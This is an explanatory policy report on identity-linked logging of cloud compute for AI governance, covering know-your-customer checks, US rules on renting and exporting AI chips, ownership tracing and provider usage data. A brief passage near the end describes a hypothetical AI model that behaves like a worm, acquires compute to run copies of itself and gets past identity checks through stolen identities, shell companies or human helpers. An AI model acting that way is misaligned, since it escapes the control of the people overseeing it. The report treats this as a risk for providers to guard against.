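# Identity-linked logging of cloud compute for AI governance: verification, records, inspection and withdrawal of access

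## What identity-linked compute logging is, and which rules require it

Identity-linked compute logging is a proposed method of governing artificial intelligence through the companies that rent out AI hardware. These companies would verify their customers' identities, record each customer's computing use, and cut off customers who broke the rules. The United States has included parts of the scheme in laws and draft laws, aiming to stop foreign hackers from renting servers under false names and Chinese companies from renting chips they are barred from buying.

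Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. Many developers rent these chips over a network from companies called compute providers, usually as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer runs its own software on the provider's machines. The provider looks after the building, power supply and network. It knows which account ordered which machines and how much it billed, but it does not ordinarily see what the customer's program is doing, whereas a chatbot's operator receives every question a user types.

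### One customer, from sign-up to cut-off

Larkfield, an invented company, wants to train a model for 60 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which are widely used GPUs from the American firm Nvidia. All figures for Larkfield are illustrative.

Before any machine starts, the provider carries out a know-your-customer (KYC) check. It collects Larkfield's registered name and address, compares them with documents, and works out who owns the company. The provider has to look beyond the name on the contract to find the beneficial owner, the party that ultimately owns or controls the customer. If a holding company owns Larkfield and a firm in another country owns the holding company, that foreign firm is the beneficial owner.

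On 3 March a Larkfield engineer signs in with a credential (a password, key or token that lets a person or program use the account) and starts 128 servers of eight chips each. She stops them on 2 May. The administrative log records both commands, as it does whenever someone starts, changes or stops a machine. The billing system counts 1,474,560 chip-hours. Telemetry, meaning hardware measurements such as power draw and network traffic, roughly indicates how hard the chips were running. Once the provider joins these records to the identity file, it can state that a particular legal entity with a particular owner had 1,024 chips for two months. The usage records and the identity file are useful mainly in combination, because even a detailed log doesn't identify a customer who used a false name, and a verified name doesn't show whether the customer hosted a shop's website or trained a model.

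Suppose that in the fifth week the provider learns that Larkfield forged its ownership papers. The provider can disable the company's credentials, stop its machines and refuse its next order. This is revocation, the withdrawal of a customer's ability to use compute it could use before. Hardware sellers have no real equivalent, because they ordinarily cannot switch off chips they have already shipped.

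### The model from banking

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. Laws against money laundering require banks to identify the people behind an account, keep records of its transactions, report suspicious ones and freeze funds when the authorities order it. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government make compute providers run KYC checks on customers who rent at the scale that the most capable models need. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers, and government and industry would adjust the threshold over time to keep ordinary customers below it. Part of their argument was that banning chip exports to a country is blunt and still lets customers there rent computing power, whereas controls on rental can limit how much a customer gets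 and end the service at any moment.

The analogy with banking works better for checking who customers are than for monitoring what they do. Shell companies and nominee owners hide customers' identities from banks and compute providers in much the same way. But a bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of each payment, which are the facts that money-laundering rules depend on. A compute provider sees machine-hours and power draw, and has to infer from them whether a customer trained a model. The customer may also be a reseller, a company that rents capacity from a provider and rents it out to its own customers. The provider then doesn't know who is using its machines, however carefully it checked the name on the contract.

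*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Egan and colleagues, set out the provider's job more fully in March 2024, dividing it into four roles: securing AI systems and infrastructure against theft and attack, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against those who break them. Identity-linked logging involves record keeping and verification, with enforcement as the last step. It also depends on security, because if a thief rents chips with a stolen credential, the provider will log the use under the wrong person's name.

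### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposed rule

American law on identity-linked compute logging began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for short periods, launched attacks from them and closed the accounts before investigators arrived. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of them. It also envisaged powers to restrict accounts from particular countries or persons. Providers had no duty under the order until the department wrote the rules.

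AI entered the picture in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to add reports on foreign customers who train large models. The department published its proposal in January 2024. The 2024 proposed rule had three main elements:

- American providers would run identification programmes for their foreign customers.
- Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same, and the American provider would answer for getting them to.
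- Providers would report to Commerce when a foreign customer's rental could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he returned to office. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports but did not affect the 2021 order, which Trump had issued himself. A proposed rule is not binding until the agency makes it final, so the 2024 text matters here mainly as a design for such a rule.

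Compared with the full scheme, the proposal had strong identity requirements but recorded little about usage. A provider would have had to determine whether each customer was American or foreign, but the identification programme would have covered only the foreign ones, so an American company could have rented any number of chips without appearing in it. The only record of what a customer did would have been the report on a large training run. The proposal did not require providers to keep a running log of how much compute each identified customer used.

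### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls applied to the chips instead. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any destination, with some exceptions. The United States and 18 allies and partners could receive chips without a licence. Buyers elsewhere could receive a limited amount each year, and operators with a special authorisation could build data centres abroad if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

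BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so the rule never operated. Even in force, it would have counted chips by the country and company that received them, without recording who used a given machine at a given time.

A narrower duty followed in January 2026. Licence terms in the Federal Register (2026) for shipping certain chips to China require the recipient to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

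### The remote access rule: what triggers it

The remaining gap was rental outside China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that from October 2023, American rules barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The wording left unclear whether chips in a Malaysian data centre were "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them, and many companies assumed they were not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly in the ranking of importers of American AI chips, partly because data centres there rented computing to Chinese customers and very likely also because some of the chips went on to China.

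The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule, is the answer to this. It is an interim final rule, meaning one that binds at once while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the last day for comments. (The rule's text has "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following a presidential order on terminology.)

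Its central provision is a new § 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it has "knowledge" that they are bound for a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing to companies from restricted countries. The same requirement applies to re-exporting the hardware from one foreign country to another or transferring it within one. Knowledge in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can need a licence without being certain of how the hardware will be used. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

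Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's speed. It equals the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group. National Law Review, not BIS, converted the BIS threshold into an equivalent amount of hardware.

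| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four or five racks of recent hardware is a small order for this industry. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive more than twice that amount, 26,900,000 TPP, each year without a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold "notably low" and predicts that more companies will cross it.

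The threshold measures the combined speed of the available chips and, on its face, does not account for how long they are used. For example, a restricted company with 800 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold while using 19,200 chip-hours, but with 700 H100s for a year it would stay under while using about 6.1 million. This is an odd measure for a rule whose stated concern is the training of advanced models, because a training run depends on the total work done. Its likely appeal is that anyone with an inventory of the chips can apply it without a usage log.

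Splitting an order between linked sites does not keep a customer under the threshold, because the rule counts their combined computing power. Morrison Foerster describe "linked data centres" as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data to operate as one, over digital as well as physical links. If Larkfield's owner were Chinese and it rented 500 H100s at one foreign site and 524 at another, each site alone would fall below the threshold, at about 7.9 and 8.3 million TPP, but if the sites were linked, their combined 16.2 million would exceed it.

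Lawyers describe the count slightly differently. WilmerHale refers to the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, and the plural suggests adding all the restricted customers together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to computing for "a" restricted company, and advises operators to track it by customer group. A data centre with two unrelated Chinese tenants using 400 H100s each would be over the threshold if the tenants are counted together, but under it if they are counted separately.

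### Which companies count as restricted

A company falls under § 744.24 if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country in Country Group D:5, the export regulations' list of countries under an American arms embargo. The location of the customer's office doesn't matter, so a Singapore subsidiary is covered if its ultimate parent is Chinese. A Singapore company with a Singapore parent is not covered, at least at this step.

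The rule incorporates the list by name, but law firms' copies of it differ. Katten name 24 countries, including Cambodia and Yemen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed Cambodia in February 2026, after the State Department lifted its embargo on the country, and Yemen does not appear in the D:5 list in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Without those two the list has 22 members, which matches National Law Review's count. Eight are in Asia and the Middle East (China, North Korea, Burma, Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Syria and Lebanon) and eight in Africa (Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zimbabwe). The others are Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela. The rule is mainly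 concerned with China, including Hong Kong. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the State Department's own list of embargoes prevails wherever the two differ, so a provider that screens against a saved copy may be screening against the wrong countries.

The control also covers computing for a customer with no tie of its own to a restricted country if that customer trains or supplies models for someone there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). This is harder to check than ownership, because registries may disclose a customer's parent company but don't list the firms it trains models for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that providers' existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

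### What the seller must find out

Unusually, BIS places this rule's identity check in the first instance on the company that sells the chips, which must learn about its customer's customers. Under Note 3 to § 744.24, the seller should obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, and be able to produce it for BIS, to show that it lacks knowledge of a forbidden use. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. BIS cites corporate restructurings and spin-offs as the reason. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers should keep the records and, when they ship without a licence, must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need permission.

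If a data centre refuses to provide information about its tenants, the regulations presume that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller may not proceed until it has resolved the doubt. The same presumption applies if the data centre is "unable" to provide the information, for instance because it sold its capacity through a reseller and never learned who was using it. This is probably the most effective clause in the rule, because BIS has no inspectors in, say, a Malaysian data centre, but the operator wants its next shipment of chips, and the supplier now has a strong reason to withhold it until the operator identifies its customers.

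The duty continues after the chips are shipped. If a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts serving restricted ones above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original import. WilmerHale note that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run.

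Operators already serving restricted companies at this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The provision does not define a "significant" volume of computing, but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to read it as the same 12 million TPP. The government decides whether to grant a licence, so operators are not guaranteed one within the 90 days.

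A data centre may serve a restricted company without a licence if the computing goes only to a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The exporter has to report the arrangement, and according to Katten the report includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks carried out. The exemption therefore depends on what the customer runs, which an IaaS provider does not ordinarily see. Katten also point to a passage in the preamble under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. They recommend confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

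In addition to § 744.24, the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. These reports link hardware to a named owner but don't cover what happens inside the data centre.

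### Whether BIS may regulate rented computing

For most of cloud computing's history, BIS held that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that an export requires a good, software or technology to go to a foreigner, whereas a customer who rents a machine receives only the results of its own calculations.

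In November 2026, BIS based the new control on the hardware, without openly abandoning this position. The licence is for sending the chips, and the identity of the eventual renters is a fact about the chips' end use. Export law has long restricted goods by end use, so the argument seems sound enough for new shipments. BIS itself calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones.

BIS's legal basis is weaker when no chips move. If a data centre that has owned its chips for two years signs a lease with a new Chinese tenant, the only new activity is a service. BIS covers the lease by treating the change in use as a transfer of goods. WilmerHale reads this as a claim to regulate the service itself, contrary to the earlier advice, and notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

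The history of a bill in Congress also counts against BIS. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to remote access through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. BIS could answer that agencies often welcome a statute confirming a power they think they already have, but an opponent in court would surely quote its support for the bill alongside its old advice that the service of providing computational capacity "would not be subject to" the regulations.

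There are signs that government agencies also disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual attribution as a sign of such a split.

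In the rule, BIS now reads an older provision, § 744.23, as having required a licence all along where a restricted company bought a data centre's computing or was its main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total. On this reading, some leases since 2023 were violations when the parties signed them, and BIS invites the companies concerned to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". Unlike the new test, the older one depends on the company's share of the computing. For example, if a restricted company rented 250 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre, it would have under 4 million TPP but still be the main user.

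### How far the remote access rule is from general logging

The largest gap in Section 744.24 is computing rented from data centres in the United States. The section governs exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips in an American data centre have undergone none of these. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not, by its terms, cover such rentals. This rule does not stop a Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Johor from renting them in Virginia. The 2024 proposed rule would have required the Virginia provider to identify that customer, so the two rules would have complemented each other fairly well had both been in force.

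Outside the United States, the rule still sorts customers by nationality of ownership. A data centre must establish that a French or Brazilian tenant has no restricted owner and is not working for a restricted company. After that, the tenant may train whatever it likes, at any scale, and the rule gives the data centre no reason to record it, because the rule's purpose is to keep computing from particular countries. A scheme for governing AI in general would need to cover domestic and allied developers, since most of the companies training the largest models are American.

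The duties concern who rents capacity and how much, and do not require a log of commands, the names of engineers or an estimate of the work done. An operator does need some ledger of capacity by customer to know when it nears 12 million TPP. The law firm Katten advises keeping one by customer group and across linked sites, and recommends contracts with rights to audit and suspend customers. An operator that followed this advice would have verified owners, a coarse record of allocation and a contractual power to cut customers off, which are roughly the elements of the whole scheme. But the audit and suspension clauses are only the firm's recommendations, and they are meant for customers with a possible link to 22 countries and Macau.

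## Verifying who the customer is

Cloud providers have often known little more about their customers than an email address and a means of payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), summarises the industry's replies to a 2021 Commerce Department consultation. Providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, but normally required those two items.

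Companies that sell access to finished AI models do somewhat more to verify customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four vendors and found that they authenticate each account and can trace requests to it, but do not carry out full KYC checks. One of them, Anthropic, collects identity documents or biometric data in defined circumstances. Authentication shows that a user holds the same credential as whoever opened the account, but it does not establish who the user is.

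A full KYC check has six steps. The provider collects the customer's details, verifies them, traces who owns the customer, checks the names against official lists, records what the customer wants the compute for, and repeats these steps when usage or ownership changes.

### All customers or only large ones

The proposed rule would have covered foreign customers of any size, including those on free trials. Egan and Heim would check only the largest customers. They suggested that checks start at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have applied to a handful of models in 2023.

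The two proposals differ because they have different targets. A hacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon, so a rule against hackers has to cover small accounts. Few customers rent enough computing power to train a leading model, so a provider can investigate each of them.

However, a threshold gives customers a reason to split their orders. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking up their deposits, a practice called structuring. Suppose full checks began at 1,000,000 chip-hours. Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, needs 1,474,560, but it could stay below the threshold by using four accounts with 368,640 each. A single provider could notice that the four accounts belonged together, but if each account were with a different provider, none of the providers would see the other three.

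*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that providers would probably need a platform for sharing information to catch this. Egan and Heim agree, but warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Refusing a customer raises the same difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its work over other providers or other countries.

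Combining the two designs seems better than using either alone. If every renter of AI chips gave basic details and only large renters went through a full investigation, providers could at least compare card numbers and addresses across the small accounts.

### What the provider collects

The proposed rule and Egan and Heim's list overlap less than one might expect.

| Information | 2024 proposed rule | Egan and Heim |
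|---|---|---|
| Company | All business names, past and present; principal place of business; jurisdiction of incorporation | Name, proof of incorporation, legal form and status, registered office, governing documents, tax number or similar identifier |
| People behind it | Beneficial owners | Beneficial owners, directors, senior managers, board members |
| Details of each person | Full legal name, address, email address, telephone number | Full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, government identification number |
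| Payment | Card or account number, virtual-currency wallet, or any other source | No field, but unclear funding is a warning sign |
| Location of use | Places from which the customer will use the service; IP addresses, with the date and time of each access | No field, but IP addresses in a country of concern are a warning sign |
| Purpose | No field | A high-level overview, and details of anyone who sublets the computing |

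The Commerce Department left out national identification numbers because public comments persuaded it that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Egan and Heim expected companies to have most of the items on their proposed list ready, since banks already require them.

An IP address is a number that identifies a device or network on the internet, and it often indicates roughly where a user is. The proposed rule would have required providers to obtain the listed information before opening an account, but a provider can record the IP addresses of sign-ins only after the account is open. These addresses would have been the closest thing in the proposal to a running log, showing when and from where someone signed in or administered the account, but not what the machines were doing.

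### Documents and other evidence

The proposed rule required providers to have a "reasonable belief" that they knew each customer's true identity. Providers could verify customers through documents, other means, or both. A provider relying on documents had to specify which ones it would accept and how it would confirm they were valid. A provider relying on other means had to describe its methods, which the rule did not prescribe.

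A search of a government registry, which Egan and Heim recommend, exposes an invented company even if its papers look perfect, but it does not expose a fraudster who uses the name and registration number of a real company. To catch that, the provider needs evidence connecting the person it is dealing with to the company, such as a reply from a telephone number that the provider found independently.

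The proposed rule would have required the provider to investigate further when the usual methods failed to verify a company or left the provider in doubt about it. The provider would then collect more information about the individuals involved, including those who signed for the account. Egan and Heim's scheme would require this deeper investigation for any sufficiently large order, even if nothing looked wrong. That is probably the safer trigger for AI training, because a provider would have no reason to doubt a well-prepared fraud.

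Providers also had to plan for customers they could not verify. They could refuse to open an account, or allow restricted use under closer monitoring while they kept trying to verify the customer, and they had to state when they would close the account. Commerce invited comments on whether customers should have any access before verification succeeded. The answer matters more for AI chips than for ordinary servers. If Larkfield could use all 1,024 of its chips during a ten-day check, it would finish a sixth of its 60-day job before the provider reached a decision. A low cap on chips during the check would largely prevent this.

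The resulting identity file would contain the details collected, a copy or description of each document, the methods and results of other checks, and an explanation of how the provider resolved any discrepancy. Providers had to keep it for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. They also had to report to Commerce how many foreign customers remained unverified, when each had received an account, and when they would close it.

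### Tracing ownership

The proposed rule defines a beneficial owner as an individual who "exercises substantial control" over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. A provider that finds a holding company behind its customer would therefore have to identify the individuals who own or control that company.

Suppose that Larkfield's American founder owns 40 per cent of the company and a Singapore firm, Marrow Holdings, owns 60 per cent. A person living in a restricted country owns 40 per cent of Marrow, and hundreds of small investors own the rest. (Marrow and these percentages are illustrative.) Multiplying along the chain gives that person's indirect stake in Larkfield:

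0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, or 24 per cent

This is below the 25 per cent threshold. If the person had 42 per cent of Marrow, they would have 25.2 per cent of Larkfield, which is above it.

However, the proposed rule did not require providers to multiply the shareholdings. Its test covered anyone who "owns or controls" a quarter of the customer, and a person with 40 per cent of Marrow can probably decide how it votes if the other shareholders are hundreds of small ones. On that reading, the person controls Marrow's whole 60 per cent of Larkfield. The proposed rule lacked the words "directly or indirectly", which appear in the Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use and would have supported that reading.

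The person could also qualify through substantial control, which Commerce left undefined and invited comments on. A right to appoint most of Larkfield's directors would presumably count. A large loan that Larkfield could not replace might count too, although it gives the lender no shares.

The answer determines whether the identification programme applies to Larkfield's account. The programme does not apply if Larkfield is incorporated in the United States and the provider finds that the company and all its beneficial owners are American. If the foreign stake is 24 per cent and carries no substantial control, the American founder is the only beneficial owner and Larkfield is exempt. If the stake is 25.2 per cent, Larkfield has a foreign beneficial owner, whom the provider must identify and verify.

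The remote access rule leads to a different result if Larkfield rents from a data centre abroad. The rule's wording on ownership checks, as quoted by the National Law Review, sets no minimum percentage, so the cautious course is to record the 24 per cent stake. The stake alone would not create a need for a licence, because that depends on where the headquarters are, and Marrow's are in Singapore. If Marrow moved its headquarters to Shenzhen, a licence would be required above the computing threshold, even if the 40 per cent shareholder had sold every share.

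An investor can avoid a percentage test by staying just under 25 per cent, and a group can avoid a headquarters test by putting a new parent company in a permitted country while the same people continue to run it. A provider that records the whole ownership chain, including percentages and headquarters, can apply both tests and reapply them if the law changes.

### Who answers for a reseller's customers

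The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal treated American resellers as providers, so they had to run their own identification programmes. They could, however, adopt their supplier's programme.

Foreign resellers are harder for American law to reach, so the proposal made the American provider answerable for them. The provider had to report on each foreign reseller's written programme every year and send Commerce a copy within ten calendar days of a request. If evidence showed that a reseller was not running its programme, the provider had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 calendar days.

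Under this arrangement, the American provider would have had the reseller's procedures and some totals, but the reseller would have kept the customers' names. An investigator tracing an attack would still have needed a foreign company's cooperation. The proposal also excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries from its definition of a provider.

The remote access rule also covers access through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review, so it puts more pressure on resellers to name their customers. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to establish who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing. For large rentals, it seems that upstream providers should require at least a contractual right to obtain those names on demand.

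### Lists, warning signs and stated purpose

Once the provider has names, it can check them against official lists. Egan and Heim propose using the Treasury's list of people and companies under financial sanctions, the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations that need licences for American technology, and any other organisations that export controls bar from advanced AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adding global watchlists and refusing large amounts of computing to anyone unverified. The identity provisions of the 2024 proposed rule do not mention checking names against lists.

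Screening depends on the earlier steps. A provider that identifies only owners holding 25 per cent or more will not check a 24 per cent shareholder against any list. Without dates of birth, a provider also has trouble telling a sanctioned person from someone with the same name.

Egan and Heim also suggest warning signs that would lead a provider to report a customer to the government:

- The customer or its owners are in a country of concern or have significant ties to one.
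- Board members have such ties, or a director or senior manager is currently affiliated with a research institution there.
- IP addresses originate in such a country, or large amounts of data flow to or from it.
- The source of the customer's money is unclear.
- The customer comes from a country that the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, classes as high-risk. In August 2023 these were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.
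- The customer wants far more computing than the leading models typically need.

A link to a Chinese university is a weak sign on its own, because many ordinary researchers have one and relying on it would produce a lot of reports about harmless people. Unexplained money behind a very large order is rarer and a more useful sign. Egan and Heim suggest that the provider could require the customer to explain its funding or lose access.

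A customer's stated purpose is weak evidence when the provider first records it. A customer can write "weather modelling" on a form, and Egan and Heim accept that such statements are hard to verify. They suggest comparing them with details of the order, such as the type of cluster, how the chips are connected and the number of chip-hours. A false purpose may do more to expose a customer after several weeks of use than on the first day, because the provider can then compare the claim with the pattern of use.

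### When to check again

The proposed rule required customers to notify the provider when they added beneficial owners, and required providers to re-verify customers' information periodically, but it did not set an interval. Notification works for honest customers who might otherwise forget, but a company that hid an owner at sign-up is unlikely to report one later. The provider therefore needs its own triggers for re-verification, such as a change in a company registry, news of a merger or a new source of payment.

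Usage can also trigger a check. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a new contract that takes a customer over the threshold would prompt one, as would an order much larger than the stated project requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, so that the check can finish before the customer crosses it.

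A customer's ownership can change without any sign of it in the account. If a Shenzhen group bought all of Marrow in the fifth week, Larkfield's name, engineers and contract could stay the same. But a foreign data centre renting 1,024 H100s to Larkfield would now be serving a restricted company above the remote access rule's threshold. If the data centre checked ownership only once a year, it could be in violation for months before it found out.

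### How well identity checks work

The best evidence comes from firms that form and sell companies. International rules require these firms to identify their customers, much as KYC rules would require compute providers to do. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 such firms in 182 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace to their owners. The researchers posed as 21 invented customers, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some looked harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism.

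Of the replies, 48 per cent did not request proper identification, and 22 per cent did not request any identity document. These figures exclude firms that ignored the email, some of which may have been turning the customer away. Even so, a buyer who kept emailing firms would soon have found one willing to sell without proper identification.

Surprisingly, firms in tax havens obeyed the rules significantly more often than firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This finding is reported in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary on the American Journal of Political Science's site. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues found the same weakness in OECD countries with data from 1,639 firms. They randomly chose which emails to the firms mentioned international law or possible penalties. Some firms had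 therefore just read about the rules, so ignorance is unlikely to explain all the failures.

The numbers are old. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) date the first round of emails to 2011–12 and describe a second in 2020–21, and many countries changed their rules over the years. A large cloud provider also has a reputation to protect and more staff than a small firm whose product may be valuable precisely because it is anonymous. An order for 1,000 chips will probably involve a sales team and a negotiated contract.

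The experiment bears most directly on ownership tracing. A provider may obtain a genuine certificate of incorporation and find the company in the registry even though the firm that formed the company never learned who really owned it. This would have been a particular problem for the 2024 proposal, which exempted American companies with American owners. The experiment found lax firms in rich countries, including the United States, so a foreign buyer could plausibly have obtained an American company and listed an American as its owner.

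Banking history suggests that companies take such duties more seriously when regulators enforce them. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. These requirements covered transaction reports, not identity checks, but a compute provider would be just as tempted to treat an unenforced duty as a formality.

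In the 2021 consultation, some commenters told Commerce that malicious hackers were savvy enough to get around identity checks. Commerce's summary includes no estimate of how often checks would fail. A check that hackers can beat can still be useful, because needing a new convincing identity for every server slows them down.

### What failures look like in the records

The traces below follow from the information that providers would collect, including the sign-in records.

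| Failure | Identity file | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Invented company with forged papers | Plausible documents | No matching entry in the registry |
| Stolen identity of a real person or company | Genuine details that pass registry and list checks | Sign-ins far from the stated locations; payment from an unrelated source; a complaint from the real person |
| Shell company with a stand-in owner | Complete and consistent papers | Unexplained funding; a very large order from a company with no visible business |
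| One customer behind several accounts | Several small, separate customers | Shared cards, wallets, telephone numbers or IP addresses |
| Unidentified customers of a reseller | One well-documented company | Varied use from many places under a single name |
| Change of owner after sign-up | Accurate on the day of the check | A merger or share sale later than the last verification |
| Stolen credential | Correct details of an honest customer | A sudden change in sign-in location and size of orders |

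All these traces can have innocent causes. Engineers travel, parent companies pay their subsidiaries' bills, and office networks often route traffic through another country. The stand-in owner is probably the hardest case, because the documents are genuine and collecting more of them doesn't help. The provider's best chance is to trace where the money comes from, or to notice that the supposed owner cannot answer simple questions about a multimillion-dollar order.

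### AI agents as customers

Egan and Heim raise the possibility that a customer could be an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute, for instance to run copies of itself. They want providers to ensure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

A full identity check should stop an AI system that applies in its own name, because it has no passport and cannot own a company. A check that requires only an email address and a working payment card is much less likely to stop it. To pass a full check, the system would have to use a stolen identity, a shell company or a human helper, as human fraudsters already do. Evidence that software is operating an account is not enough to identify such a system, because honest customers also automate their orders. The provider has to establish that a real person or company authorised the software and will take responsibility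 for what it does.

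## Recording what each customer runs and how much compute it uses

Governing AI through cloud rental requires providers to link each verified customer to particular machines and an amount of computing. Providers already collect most of the information they need, because they bill by the machine and the hour and monitor their hardware for faults. They don't collect the customer's code and data, so they have to infer what a machine was doing from indirect evidence.

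### Five kinds of data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts the data available to a provider into five kinds. It draws on the privacy policies of several large and small providers, and on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
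| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster (linked servers) | Power consumption, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing how the program runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node (a single server) | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some do | Only by changing how the program runs, probably at a cost in speed |
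| Workload content | Code, training data, training settings | No | Not applicable, since providers do not inspect it |

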